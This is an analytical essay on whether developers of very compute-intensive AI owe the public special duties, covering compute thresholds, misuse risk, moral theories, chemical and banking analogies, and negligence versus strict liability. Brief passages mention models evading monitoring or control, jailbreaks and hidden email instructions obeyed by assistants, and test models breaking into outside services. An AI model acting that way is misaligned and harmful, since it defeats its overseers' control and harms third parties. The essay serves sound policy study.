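# Whether developers of compute-intensive AI owe special duties to the public when misuse could do great harm

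## What the question means

Companies train today's most capable artificial intelligence models on thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. They then run the models in large data centres for millions of users. Most of those users write software, draft letters or look things up, but a few might want help breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen. Lawmakers and legal scholars have begun to ask what the companies owe to the people such misuse would hurt, most of whom have no contract with the companies.

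The central claim in that debate is that if a developer controls a very large amount of computing power, and people could use its systems to do great harm, it has duties to the public that other companies do not have, in proportion to what its systems make possible. The claim has four parts, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Whether a developer would owe the duty depends on how much computing power it uses, which could matter for different reasons. Heavy use may be a sign that a system is dangerous. It may show that a company can afford precautions and compensation. Or computing power may be a kind of power in its own right, because many people need it and few have it. The duty someone proposes depends heavily on which reason they have in mind.

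Misuse potential is how much harm people could do on purpose with a system's help. It differs from marginal risk, which is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that recites a recipe from a common chemistry textbook has some misuse potential but almost no marginal risk. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. It does not count a risk as catastrophic if the risk comes from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

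A public-interest obligation is a legal duty that a company owes to the public, not only to its customers or shareholders. Every company has some such duties. A chemical plant may not poison the river, and a haulage firm must compensate a cyclist injured by its driver's carelessness. Almost everyone therefore accepts that AI developers owe the public something, but people disagree about whether they owe more than other companies do.

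Proportion means that the duty grows with the danger. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That is a statement of intent and doesn't specify what a regulator should measure. Nobody can measure misuse potential directly, so legislators have mostly used computing power, which they can count. How well it predicts danger is disputed.

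### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. In the laws, a figure such as 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) is the total number of operations, not the number per second.

An AI model requires compute both to train and to run. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model handles its data well. Training compute is the total number of operations used to build the model, including later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Inference compute is what the finished model needs each time it answers a question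 or carries out a task.

For language models there is a simple way to estimate the training figure. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that offer general-purpose models, gives this approximation for large models of the common transformer design in which every parameter takes part in every step:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that developers split their text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change in response takes about four more.

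Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The example is realistic. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That number falls between two legal thresholds. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. The example is more than three times that threshold. In the United States the usual threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and the example reaches only a little over a third of it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026),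 from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Illinois became the third state to adopt the same core template, after California and New York. The same model can therefore be subject to special rules in the EU but not in California.

A company can also calculate compute from its hardware use. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, as one of the Commission's examples assumes, training the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 20 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would finish in twelve weeks. The same cluster would need almost eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

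These totals depend on which compute is counted. The Commission wants companies to include the compute they spend on generating private synthetic data, even data they later throw away. It lets them leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. Companies may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

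Training a model takes vastly more compute than producing a single answer, but inference adds up across many users. Running a model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model spends about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer of a thousand tokens. It would have to give some 45 billion such answers before inference used as much compute as training, and popular services do operate at about that scale. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP count only training compute.

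Several laws define frontier models by training compute. In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on how to regulate such systems, found that the word "frontier" covered two ideas. One is the models at or near the leading edge at a given time. The other is every model above some threshold of riskiness, which eventually includes models far behind the best. A compute threshold in a statute is closer to the second idea. Newer models overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, long ago, but it is still above the EU threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Legislators have partly allowed for this. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and from 2027 a California agency must advise the legislature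 each year on whether to update the state's.

### Why so few companies train at this scale

Renting the chips for the example run would be expensive but not prohibitive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that similar chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that rate, 20 million hours would cost $30 million to $60 million, and the run would cost more if the chips ran less efficiently. The leading companies have spent much more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

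The cost of the final training run also understates the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training of models the company released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found the same pattern, at much smaller scale, at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took 23 and 12 per cent of the research compute budget. Three companies are a small sample, and a firm that copies what the leaders have learned may need fewer experiments, but a firm that wants to be among the leaders has to pay for the experiments as well as the final run.

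Total spending has grown accordingly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also calculates that a typical AI data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs $38 billion in capital before it opens and another $0.9 billion a year to operate.

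Some frontier developers own their data centres, while others rent computing power from compute providers, the companies that own the data centres. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues found that three providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the market outside China. Most major developers of large models were subsidiaries or partners of these three. "A developer with very large compute" can therefore mean a company that owns the machines or one that rents them, and a duty that makes sense for an owner may not make sense for a renter.

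Few models are involved so far. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the largest being xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that only a handful exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, but cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, a rule written for a few very large models will cover many more within a few years.

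### Misuse, accidents and unauthorised action

People who worry about dangerous AI often have different events in mind. In a case of misuse, someone wants to cause harm and the system helps them do it. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a model gets a drug dose wrong or a coding agent deletes the wrong database. In a third kind of case, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user approved, such as evading the software that monitors it.

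The arguments about duty differ between misuse, accidents and unauthorised action by the system. When someone misuses a system, there is another wrongdoer between the developer and the victim, and the developer can answer that the attacker made the choice. Anyone who still holds the developer responsible has to show that it could foresee such attackers and that its system made a real difference to what they could do. An accident raises neither problem in that form. It resembles a brake failure, a kind of case courts have handled for generations. When a system acts without authorisation, there may be no outside culprit, which leaves the developer closer to the harm. The developer's most likely defence is that nobody could have predicted what the system did.

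Statutes do not always separate these cases. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, in part, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is unauthorised action. The unsupervised cyberattack could be either, since a criminal might launch it and leave it to run, or the system might start it unprompted. An attack that a hacker directs step by step with a model's help is clearly misuse, but it seems to fall outside the definition.

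### Three forms of duty, four positions

A duty to prevent harm applies before anything goes wrong. The developer has to test its model, guard it against theft, restrict access to dangerous functions or delay a release. If it skips a required step, it breaks the duty even if nobody gets hurt.

A duty to pay for harm applies once the harm has occurred. Under a negligence rule, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took care. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand, but it still chooses which precautions to take.

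A duty to serve the public on fair terms concerns access more than attacks. Railways and electricity networks have long had to serve customers without unfair discrimination and at reasonable prices. Sastry and colleagues compare access to compute with access to the internet and its undersea cables, "and perhaps even to energy infrastructure". They use the comparison to explain why governments care about having domestic computing capacity, not to argue for utility regulation, but any argument for such regulation depends on a comparison of this kind being sound.

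These duties can conflict. A company that must serve everyone cannot easily turn away a customer who looks suspicious, but a duty to prevent misuse may require it to. Legislators can also relax one duty in exchange for another. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the Act that the state passed in 2026, would free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer meets conditions that include publishing a safety and security protocol.

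People take four positions on these possibilities. Some think the law should require developers to take precautions against misuse, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Others prefer to rely on liability, so that a developer pays when its system contributes to serious harm but decides for itself how to prevent it. A third group wants the owners of the infrastructure to provide computing power, or the AI services that run on it, on fair terms, as utilities do. A fourth group rejects all of these proposals, arguing that AI developers owe the public the same duties as any other company and that the size of their computers doesn't justify asking for more.

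## The case for duties that rise with capability

People who want the law to require precautions from AI developers begin with a moral rule that applies to everyone. Anyone who puts others in danger has to take care, and the greater the danger, the more care they have to take. Frontier developers, on this view, put the public in unusual danger and so owe it unusual care. The full argument has five premises:

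1. When a developer builds and releases a powerful system, it exposes people to a risk of serious harm that they did not agree to bear.
2. The developer knows more about the system than anyone else does.
3. The developer can reduce the risk at its source, before the system reaches anyone who would misuse it.
4. The developer profits from the activity that creates the risk.
5. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk without their consent, and can reduce it, owes them precautions in proportion to the risk.

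If all five are true, developers owe the public preventive duties, and they owe more as their systems make more harm possible. These duties are special only in size, since a haulage firm is subject to the same rule and owes less because a lorry can do less harm.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the developer creates the risk. If criminals could do exactly as much harm without the system, that premise would be false, and the developer would be a capable bystander. It might still have some duty to help, but so would every security company and government laboratory with the relevant skills, and the duty would not come from building AI.

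Dropping the premise about knowledge weakens the argument less. A developer that could not have known what its system could do has an excuse for the harm, but it chose to release the system without finding out. In that case, the developer's duty is to test for dangers it does not yet know about.

A developer always has some control over the risk before release, because it can decide not to release the system. It has almost none after publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer with no control could take no precautions and could only pay for the harm afterwards.

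The argument does not need the premise about profit, because a university laboratory that gives a dangerous model away exposes the public to the same risk as a company that sells it. Profit does matter in deciding who should pay for the precautions, since it seems unfair for a company to keep the gains and leave strangers with the danger.

Opponents mostly attack the moral rule itself, for instance by arguing that only the person who misuses a system is responsible for the resulting harm. But even people who accept the rule have to limit it, because nobody can live without imposing some risk on others.

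### Why imposing a risk creates a duty

Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet few people think driving is wrong. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that the test is whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, and each gains from the freedom to drive, but a pilot endangers people in the houses below who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a broader test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

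A patient whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack is more like the householder than the driver, since she poses no similar danger to the developer. The developer fares better under Hansson's test, because it can answer that she also benefits from AI, perhaps through better medicine. That is a serious answer, but it applies only to risks that can't be separated from the benefits. If the developer skipped a cheap safety check that would have exposed the danger, the patient could have had the same medicine with less risk, and the benefits do not justify the extra risk.

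In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that our special duties to family, friends and clients all arise because these people are vulnerable to our choices. Duties grounded this way do not depend on who created the risk, and they increase with the degree of vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on a philosophy blog, states Goodin's principle as saying that we acquire special responsibilities towards others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to our choices and actions or depend on them.

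Goodin also held that people are always vulnerable to particular agents and threats. A hospital is vulnerable to the criminal who attacks it and to technicians who may fail to update its software. It is vulnerable to an AI developer if the developer's system would let the criminal do something he otherwise could not. If he could do it just as well with another freely available model, the developer's decision makes no difference to the hospital. Goodin's principle therefore supports a duty based on marginal risk, not on everything a system could conceivably help with.

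The principle also implies broader duties than many supporters of frontier regulation want. Goodin gave great weight to a person's "special ability to help", and the blog essay illustrates this with an airline passenger who stops breathing. A passenger trained in resuscitation has a stronger duty to resuscitate him than an untrained one, although neither caused the emergency. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software might have a duty to help hospitals repair them, even if the model had not increased the danger.

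According to the essay, only people under actual threat are specially vulnerable, such as a child struggling in a lake, unlike one walking along the shore. An opponent could say that the public, like the child on the shore, is not yet under threat. But if a developer's duty began only when an attack was under way, it would often begin too late to be of use. A lifeguard can wait until a child is in trouble and still save her, whereas a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

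Goodin's account is harder to apply when several companies release similar systems. Each can say that the public is not vulnerable to its choice in particular, since the others would supply the same capability anyway. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed harms of this sort in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), with clothing as her main example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and nobody could trace a particular worker's mistreatment to a particular purchase. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame for it, and that those with more power to influence the process have more responsibility. In the fuller version of 2006 she added other grounds, including collective ability, by which people who already belong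 to organisations capable of joint action have more reason to act.

Young's account of the factory owners applies readily to AI companies. A developer that spends two more months on testing may lose customers, just as an owner who pays for better ventilation may lose orders to one who doesn't. Young did not think such pressure ended anyone's responsibility. People can change such a competitive process only by acting together, and she noted that governments commonly justify labour standards as stopping unscrupulous employers from undercutting decent ones. A few large companies with safety teams and lobbyists can coordinate far more easily than millions of shoppers.

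But Young was writing about injustice that continues while institutions operate normally, and a single attacker who uses a chatbot does not fit that description well. She reserved ordinary blame for people who commit identifiable wrongs. The responsibility she described is also political and extends to consumers and even to the victims, so it cannot by itself justify fining one company. Goodin better supports a legal duty on an individual developer. Young's argument is more useful for explaining why all developers should be under the same rules.

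### How the argument entered AI policy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the policy argument that much later work has drawn on. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper focuses on models that could pose severe risks to public safety and identifies three problems that ordinary regulation would miss.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) describes an "unexpected capabilities problem," in which a model turns out to have dangerous abilities that its developer did not foresee. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, but researchers have reported that particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Other researchers dispute that such jumps are real. Less controversially, users keep finding abilities after release. They discovered, for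 example, that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and connecting a model to a search engine or other tools gives it further abilities. A developer's tests before release may therefore miss what the model can do a year later.

The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to block even the dangers they know about. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, which an AI assistant may then obey. Attackers' requests are often harmless except for their purpose, so a safeguard strict enough to stop them will also obstruct honest users.

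The proliferation problem concerns how quickly capabilities spread. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a leading model than could build one. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week people posted copies on several websites. The next month, a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that this method did not match ChatGPT's abilities. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer released it.

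These problems weaken the premises about knowledge and control. The developer knows more than anyone else but may not know enough, and its control may end within days. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the duties should start during development, while the developer still has the only copy, although a critic could conclude that preventive duties would achieve little. They recommended safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement by a public authority. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other measures looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

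In 2026 the American government took a step in that direction without a licensing law. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a brief from the American advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration in June effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It wants a government authority to set binding standards in advance, with a defined procedure for stopping a deployment in the most serious cases.

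Duties can also rise in stages. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how existing requirements might tighten as systems become more dangerous. At first, a developer would only tell the government about a large training run. Later it would have to submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station does, and eventually it might need approval. Similarly, a requirement to report safety test results could become a requirement to get a regulator's authorisation before release. Belfield expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what frontier development costs. He acknowledged that his plan depends on the most capable systems continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, because otherwise it would affect more than a handful of very rich companies.

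### What "proportionate" could mean in a statute

After vetoing the bill SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to help the state develop an approach to governing AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), described well-designed regulation as proportionate. Under this approach, a company's obligations should match the risk it poses, stay within what it has the resources to carry out, and not be so heavy that they curb innovation.

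That principle bases duties on both a model's risk and its developer's resources, and these two standards can conflict. A small company might build a very dangerous model, which would call for heavy duties by the first standard and light ones by the second. Bommasani and colleagues recognised that small organisations can develop influential and risky models, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and advised against setting duties by general features of a company such as its number of employees. The moral argument also supports this advice, because a developer's shortage of staff does not reduce the danger to a hospital's patients. A government worried about small firms would therefore do better to subsidise their testing than to excuse them from it.

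A legislator who wants to apply the principle has to break risk down into parts. Severity is how much harm a successful attack would do. Likelihood is the chance of such an attack in a given year if the system is available. The developer's contribution is the share of that chance that would disappear if the system did not exist. Its ability to prevent harm is the share of its contribution that a given precaution would remove. Multiplying the four gives the harm that the precaution prevents:

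harm prevented per year = severity × likelihood × contribution × ability to prevent

The law could require a precaution whenever the harm it prevents exceeds its full cost, including the cost to honest users. In a hypothetical comparison with invented figures, criminals might use either of two AI systems to attack a regional electricity grid, and the precaution is a programme of testing and identity checks for risky uses.

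| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a successful attack | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly likelihood without the system | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Yearly likelihood with the system | 0.50% | 1.20% |
| Developer's contribution | 4% | 60% |
| Share of that contribution the precaution removes | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per year | $1 million | $36 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $8 million | $8 million |

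Both systems could help someone cause the same disaster, but the law would require the programme only for System B. A rule based on misuse potential alone would treat the two systems alike, and so would a rule based on company size if the same company had built both.

In practice nobody will know these figures this precisely. If the estimate of the danger System B adds is ten times too high, the programme prevents $3.6 million of harm a year and is not worth its cost, whereas if the estimate is ten times too low, the programme prevents $360 million. A legislator would probably have to use broad bands instead of exact numbers. A developer might have to test every model for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards if the tests showed that a model gave criminals meaningful help, and delay release if the safeguards failed. How much help present systems give is a separate empirical question.

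It also makes more sense to measure a developer's ability to prevent harm just before release, when the company can still change its plans, than afterward. Suppose the developer of System B publishes it as an open-weight model. Identity checks become useless because anyone can run a copy, and the developer's ability to prevent harm falls almost to zero. If the law measured ability at that point, a developer could escape its duties by giving up control.

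The formula also gives every dollar of expected harm the same weight, whether it comes from frequent small thefts or a rare catastrophe. A legislator might reasonably demand more protection against the catastrophe, because it could kill people whom no one can compensate. Better data would not settle how to weigh severity, because that is a moral choice.

### The analogy with dangerous chemicals

European law already ties duties to a measurable quantity in one hazardous industry. The EU's Seveso III directive, adopted in 2012, is named after an Italian town that dioxin from a nearby chemical plant contaminated in 1976. The directive sets two threshold quantities for most of the dangerous substances it lists. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine enters the lower tier, and at 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier. For petrol and other petroleum products, the thresholds are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes.

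An operator cannot avoid the rules by keeping several substances just below their thresholds. It must divide the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold, then add the results for substances with the same type of hazard. Six tonnes of chlorine is 0.6 of its 10-tonne lower-tier threshold, and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene is 0.5 of its 0.3-tonne threshold. The total is 1.1, which puts the site in the lower tier.

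All operators covered by the directive must take the measures necessary to prevent major accidents, notify the authorities and write a prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also submit a detailed safety report and prepare an internal emergency plan. Authorities normally inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. If an operator's preventive measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit it from running the site.

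The case for these duties on plant operators closely resembles the case for duties on AI developers. People living near a plant did not agree to the danger, while the operator knows the plant and can reduce the danger by storing less. The directive also rightly bases duties on danger rather than company size, so a small firm with 30 tonnes of chlorine has heavier duties than a multinational with five tonnes.

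The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most for compute thresholds, which is whether the measured quantity itself causes the harm. If a tank ruptures, the stored chlorine injures people, and 20 tonnes can injure more people than 10 tonnes. The compute that trained a model is used up before anyone uses the model, like the electricity a factory used to make the chlorine. If the factory needed half as much electricity, the gas would be just as poisonous. The compute available for running a model is closer to a stored quantity, because it limits how many copies can work at once, but the main legal thresholds are based on training compute.

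The Seveso Directive's thresholds also differ by substance because chemists know how much more dangerous phosgene is than petrol. A compute threshold is the same for a model that excels at biology and one that writes advertisements. To follow the directive more closely, legislators would have to list dangerous capabilities and set tiers for each. That would require reliable tests, and the science of testing AI models is much less mature than toxicology.

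The Seveso Directive's methods suit some of a developer's duties better than others. A developer can secure its data centre against theft much as an operator secures a tank. But a chemical plant stays where it is, so a town can plan its evacuation and keep new houses at a distance. Planning around a site won't protect people from a copied model, which can assist an attack anywhere. The directive also deals mainly with accidents, whereas a person misusing a model looks for ways around the precautions.

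### The analogy with large banks

Banking law places stricter requirements on banks whose failure would do more harm to others. When a very large bank collapses, it can bring down its creditors and cut off lending to businesses that never dealt with it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the rule that subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

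International standards are stricter for banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, scores these banks on size, connections with other financial firms, the difficulty of replacing their services, complexity and cross-border activity. The higher a bank's score, the more of its funding must come from shareholders, who absorb losses before creditors do. The extra requirement ranges from 1 to 3.5 per cent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

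Supervisors set the extra requirement with a definite idea of proportion in mind. If the failure of one bank would do more harm than the failure of another, it should be correspondingly less likely, so that the expected harm is about the same:

p₁ × H₁ = p₂ × H₂

Here p is the probability that a bank fails and H is the harm its failure would do to the rest of the economy. If an ordinary large bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a bank whose failure would do five times as much harm should have only a 0.2 per cent chance.

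Applied to AI, this standard would set a ceiling on risk, which is stricter than weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. If no safeguard could bring System B's added danger below the ceiling, the developer would have to hold the system back, however expensive the delay. Supporters of strong duties may prefer that result for catastrophic risks, though it would also deny the public any good the system could do.

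Banking also shows that a threshold based only on size can miss an important institution. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion threshold, when it failed in March 2023. The US government nevertheless judged that the failure threatened the wider financial system, and it protected all of the bank's depositors. The Basel score is harder to calculate but less likely to overlook a bank that matters for reasons other than size. An AI regulator could similarly combine test results, numbers of users and compute.

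An AI company most resembles a bank when many people depend on it. If thousands of hospitals and banks relied on a single model, its sudden loss could spread harm much as a bank failure does, and the number of dependent customers would be a sensible measure of the danger. That number would be a less suitable measure of the danger from misuse, because even a model with few users could help someone make a weapon.

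Bank supervisors also have long records of losses from which to estimate how much capital a bank needs. An AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, so any precise surcharge would be largely guesswork. Capital protects the public from a bank's collapse by absorbing the losses that would cause it. Extra capital at an AI developer would not stop a criminal from misusing its model, although it would help the developer compensate the victims.

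## The case for making developers pay for harm

People who favour liability would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay if their systems contribute to serious harm. Legislators who require precautions have to choose them in advance. American courts can already order developers to pay under tort law, which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully injure. Judges made most of that law case by case, so it covers a new technology before any legislature acts. People disagree about whether negligence, the ordinary rule in tort law, is strict enough for frontier developers, or whether these developers should pay even when they were careful.

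### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury and that she suffered a loss. A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in its position. Following industry practice is not always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the cost of the cargo lost because the tug lacked one.

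Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later turned the comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of the loss, P should be the size of that reduction.

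Under this test, the duty already rises with the danger. In the earlier comparison of two AI systems that criminals might use against an electricity grid, only the developer of System B would be negligent if it skipped the $8 million programme of testing and identity checks.

If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its system still helps someone cause harm, the victims cannot recover anything from the developer under negligence law.

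### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that the law makes people who do them pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a person who loses a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about water that escaped from a reservoir into a nearby mine.

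American judges often decide whether an activity qualifies by consulting the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law. Section 520 of the second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for the judge to weigh together:

1. whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great
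3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how common the activity is
5. whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the third Restatement (2010) replaces the list with two conditions. An activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

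Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI pass the older test. She compares AI to nuclear power, whose creators also admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. She would drop the factors about common usage and place, which fit AI badly because people use it everywhere and software isn't tied to a location. She works through the case of a tool that picks patients for extra medical care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. Because that harm came from a flawed tool and involved no criminal, her analysis does not show that the test would cover misuse.

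Weil argues that training frontier models clearly meets the condition that an activity not be in common usage, at least with current technology, because it takes enormous computing resources. He thinks the open question under the third Restatement is whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that models with dangerous abilities will soon spread to many developers, including foreign ones, and that the argument will weaken as this happens.

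A more immediate difficulty is that the Restatement's own commentary treats the supply of gas and electricity as common usage, even where a single company does it, because the mains and wires reach most homes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like a gas main than a blasting site. A court would have to decide whether the activity was training the model, which few companies do, or supplying it to the public, which affects nearly everyone.

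### The argument for strict liability

Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued for making developers pay for harm in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and other outside services. He relies largely on developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at exploiting security flaws and that safeguards will never be perfect. Some danger to other people's computers therefore remains however careful the developer is, just as blasting with dynamite carries some danger from flying debris however careful the crew is.

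Under Porcaro's proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. If the user were a hacker who had disappeared, the host would pay. Judges and juries would no longer have to work through the latest research to decide what reasonable care meant.

Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property rather than stolen data and financial loss. That would exclude much cybercrime, though not an attack that injured patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment. His argument is strongest for the incident that prompted it, in which the developer ran the test itself and no outsider had asked the models to attack anyone.

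Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the economic argument. When a developer releases a risky system, strangers bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. Governments can do this for carbon dioxide with a tax, because every tonne adds about the same amount to the danger and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks liability suits AI better, because nobody knows in advance how much risk a given release adds, but investigators can often trace harm to a system and its developer after an incident.

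In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) prefers strict liability to negligence because he expects courts to ask too narrow a question about care. He imagines a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, without examining its decision to build such a system at all. A company that must pay for all the harm has a reason to reconsider that decision and to look for safety methods that are not yet established.

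Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could reason the same way about an AI model. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that lawyers expect the first argument to fail, but the early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. Courts may be more forgiving of a developer when a stranger used its model to carry out a cyberattack.

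### Whether strict liability reaches misuse

When a criminal misuses a model to do harm, the criminal's choice does not automatically excuse everyone who made the crime easier. Under section 19 of the third Restatement, a person can be negligent because their conduct foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks, because the lock is there to keep intruders out.

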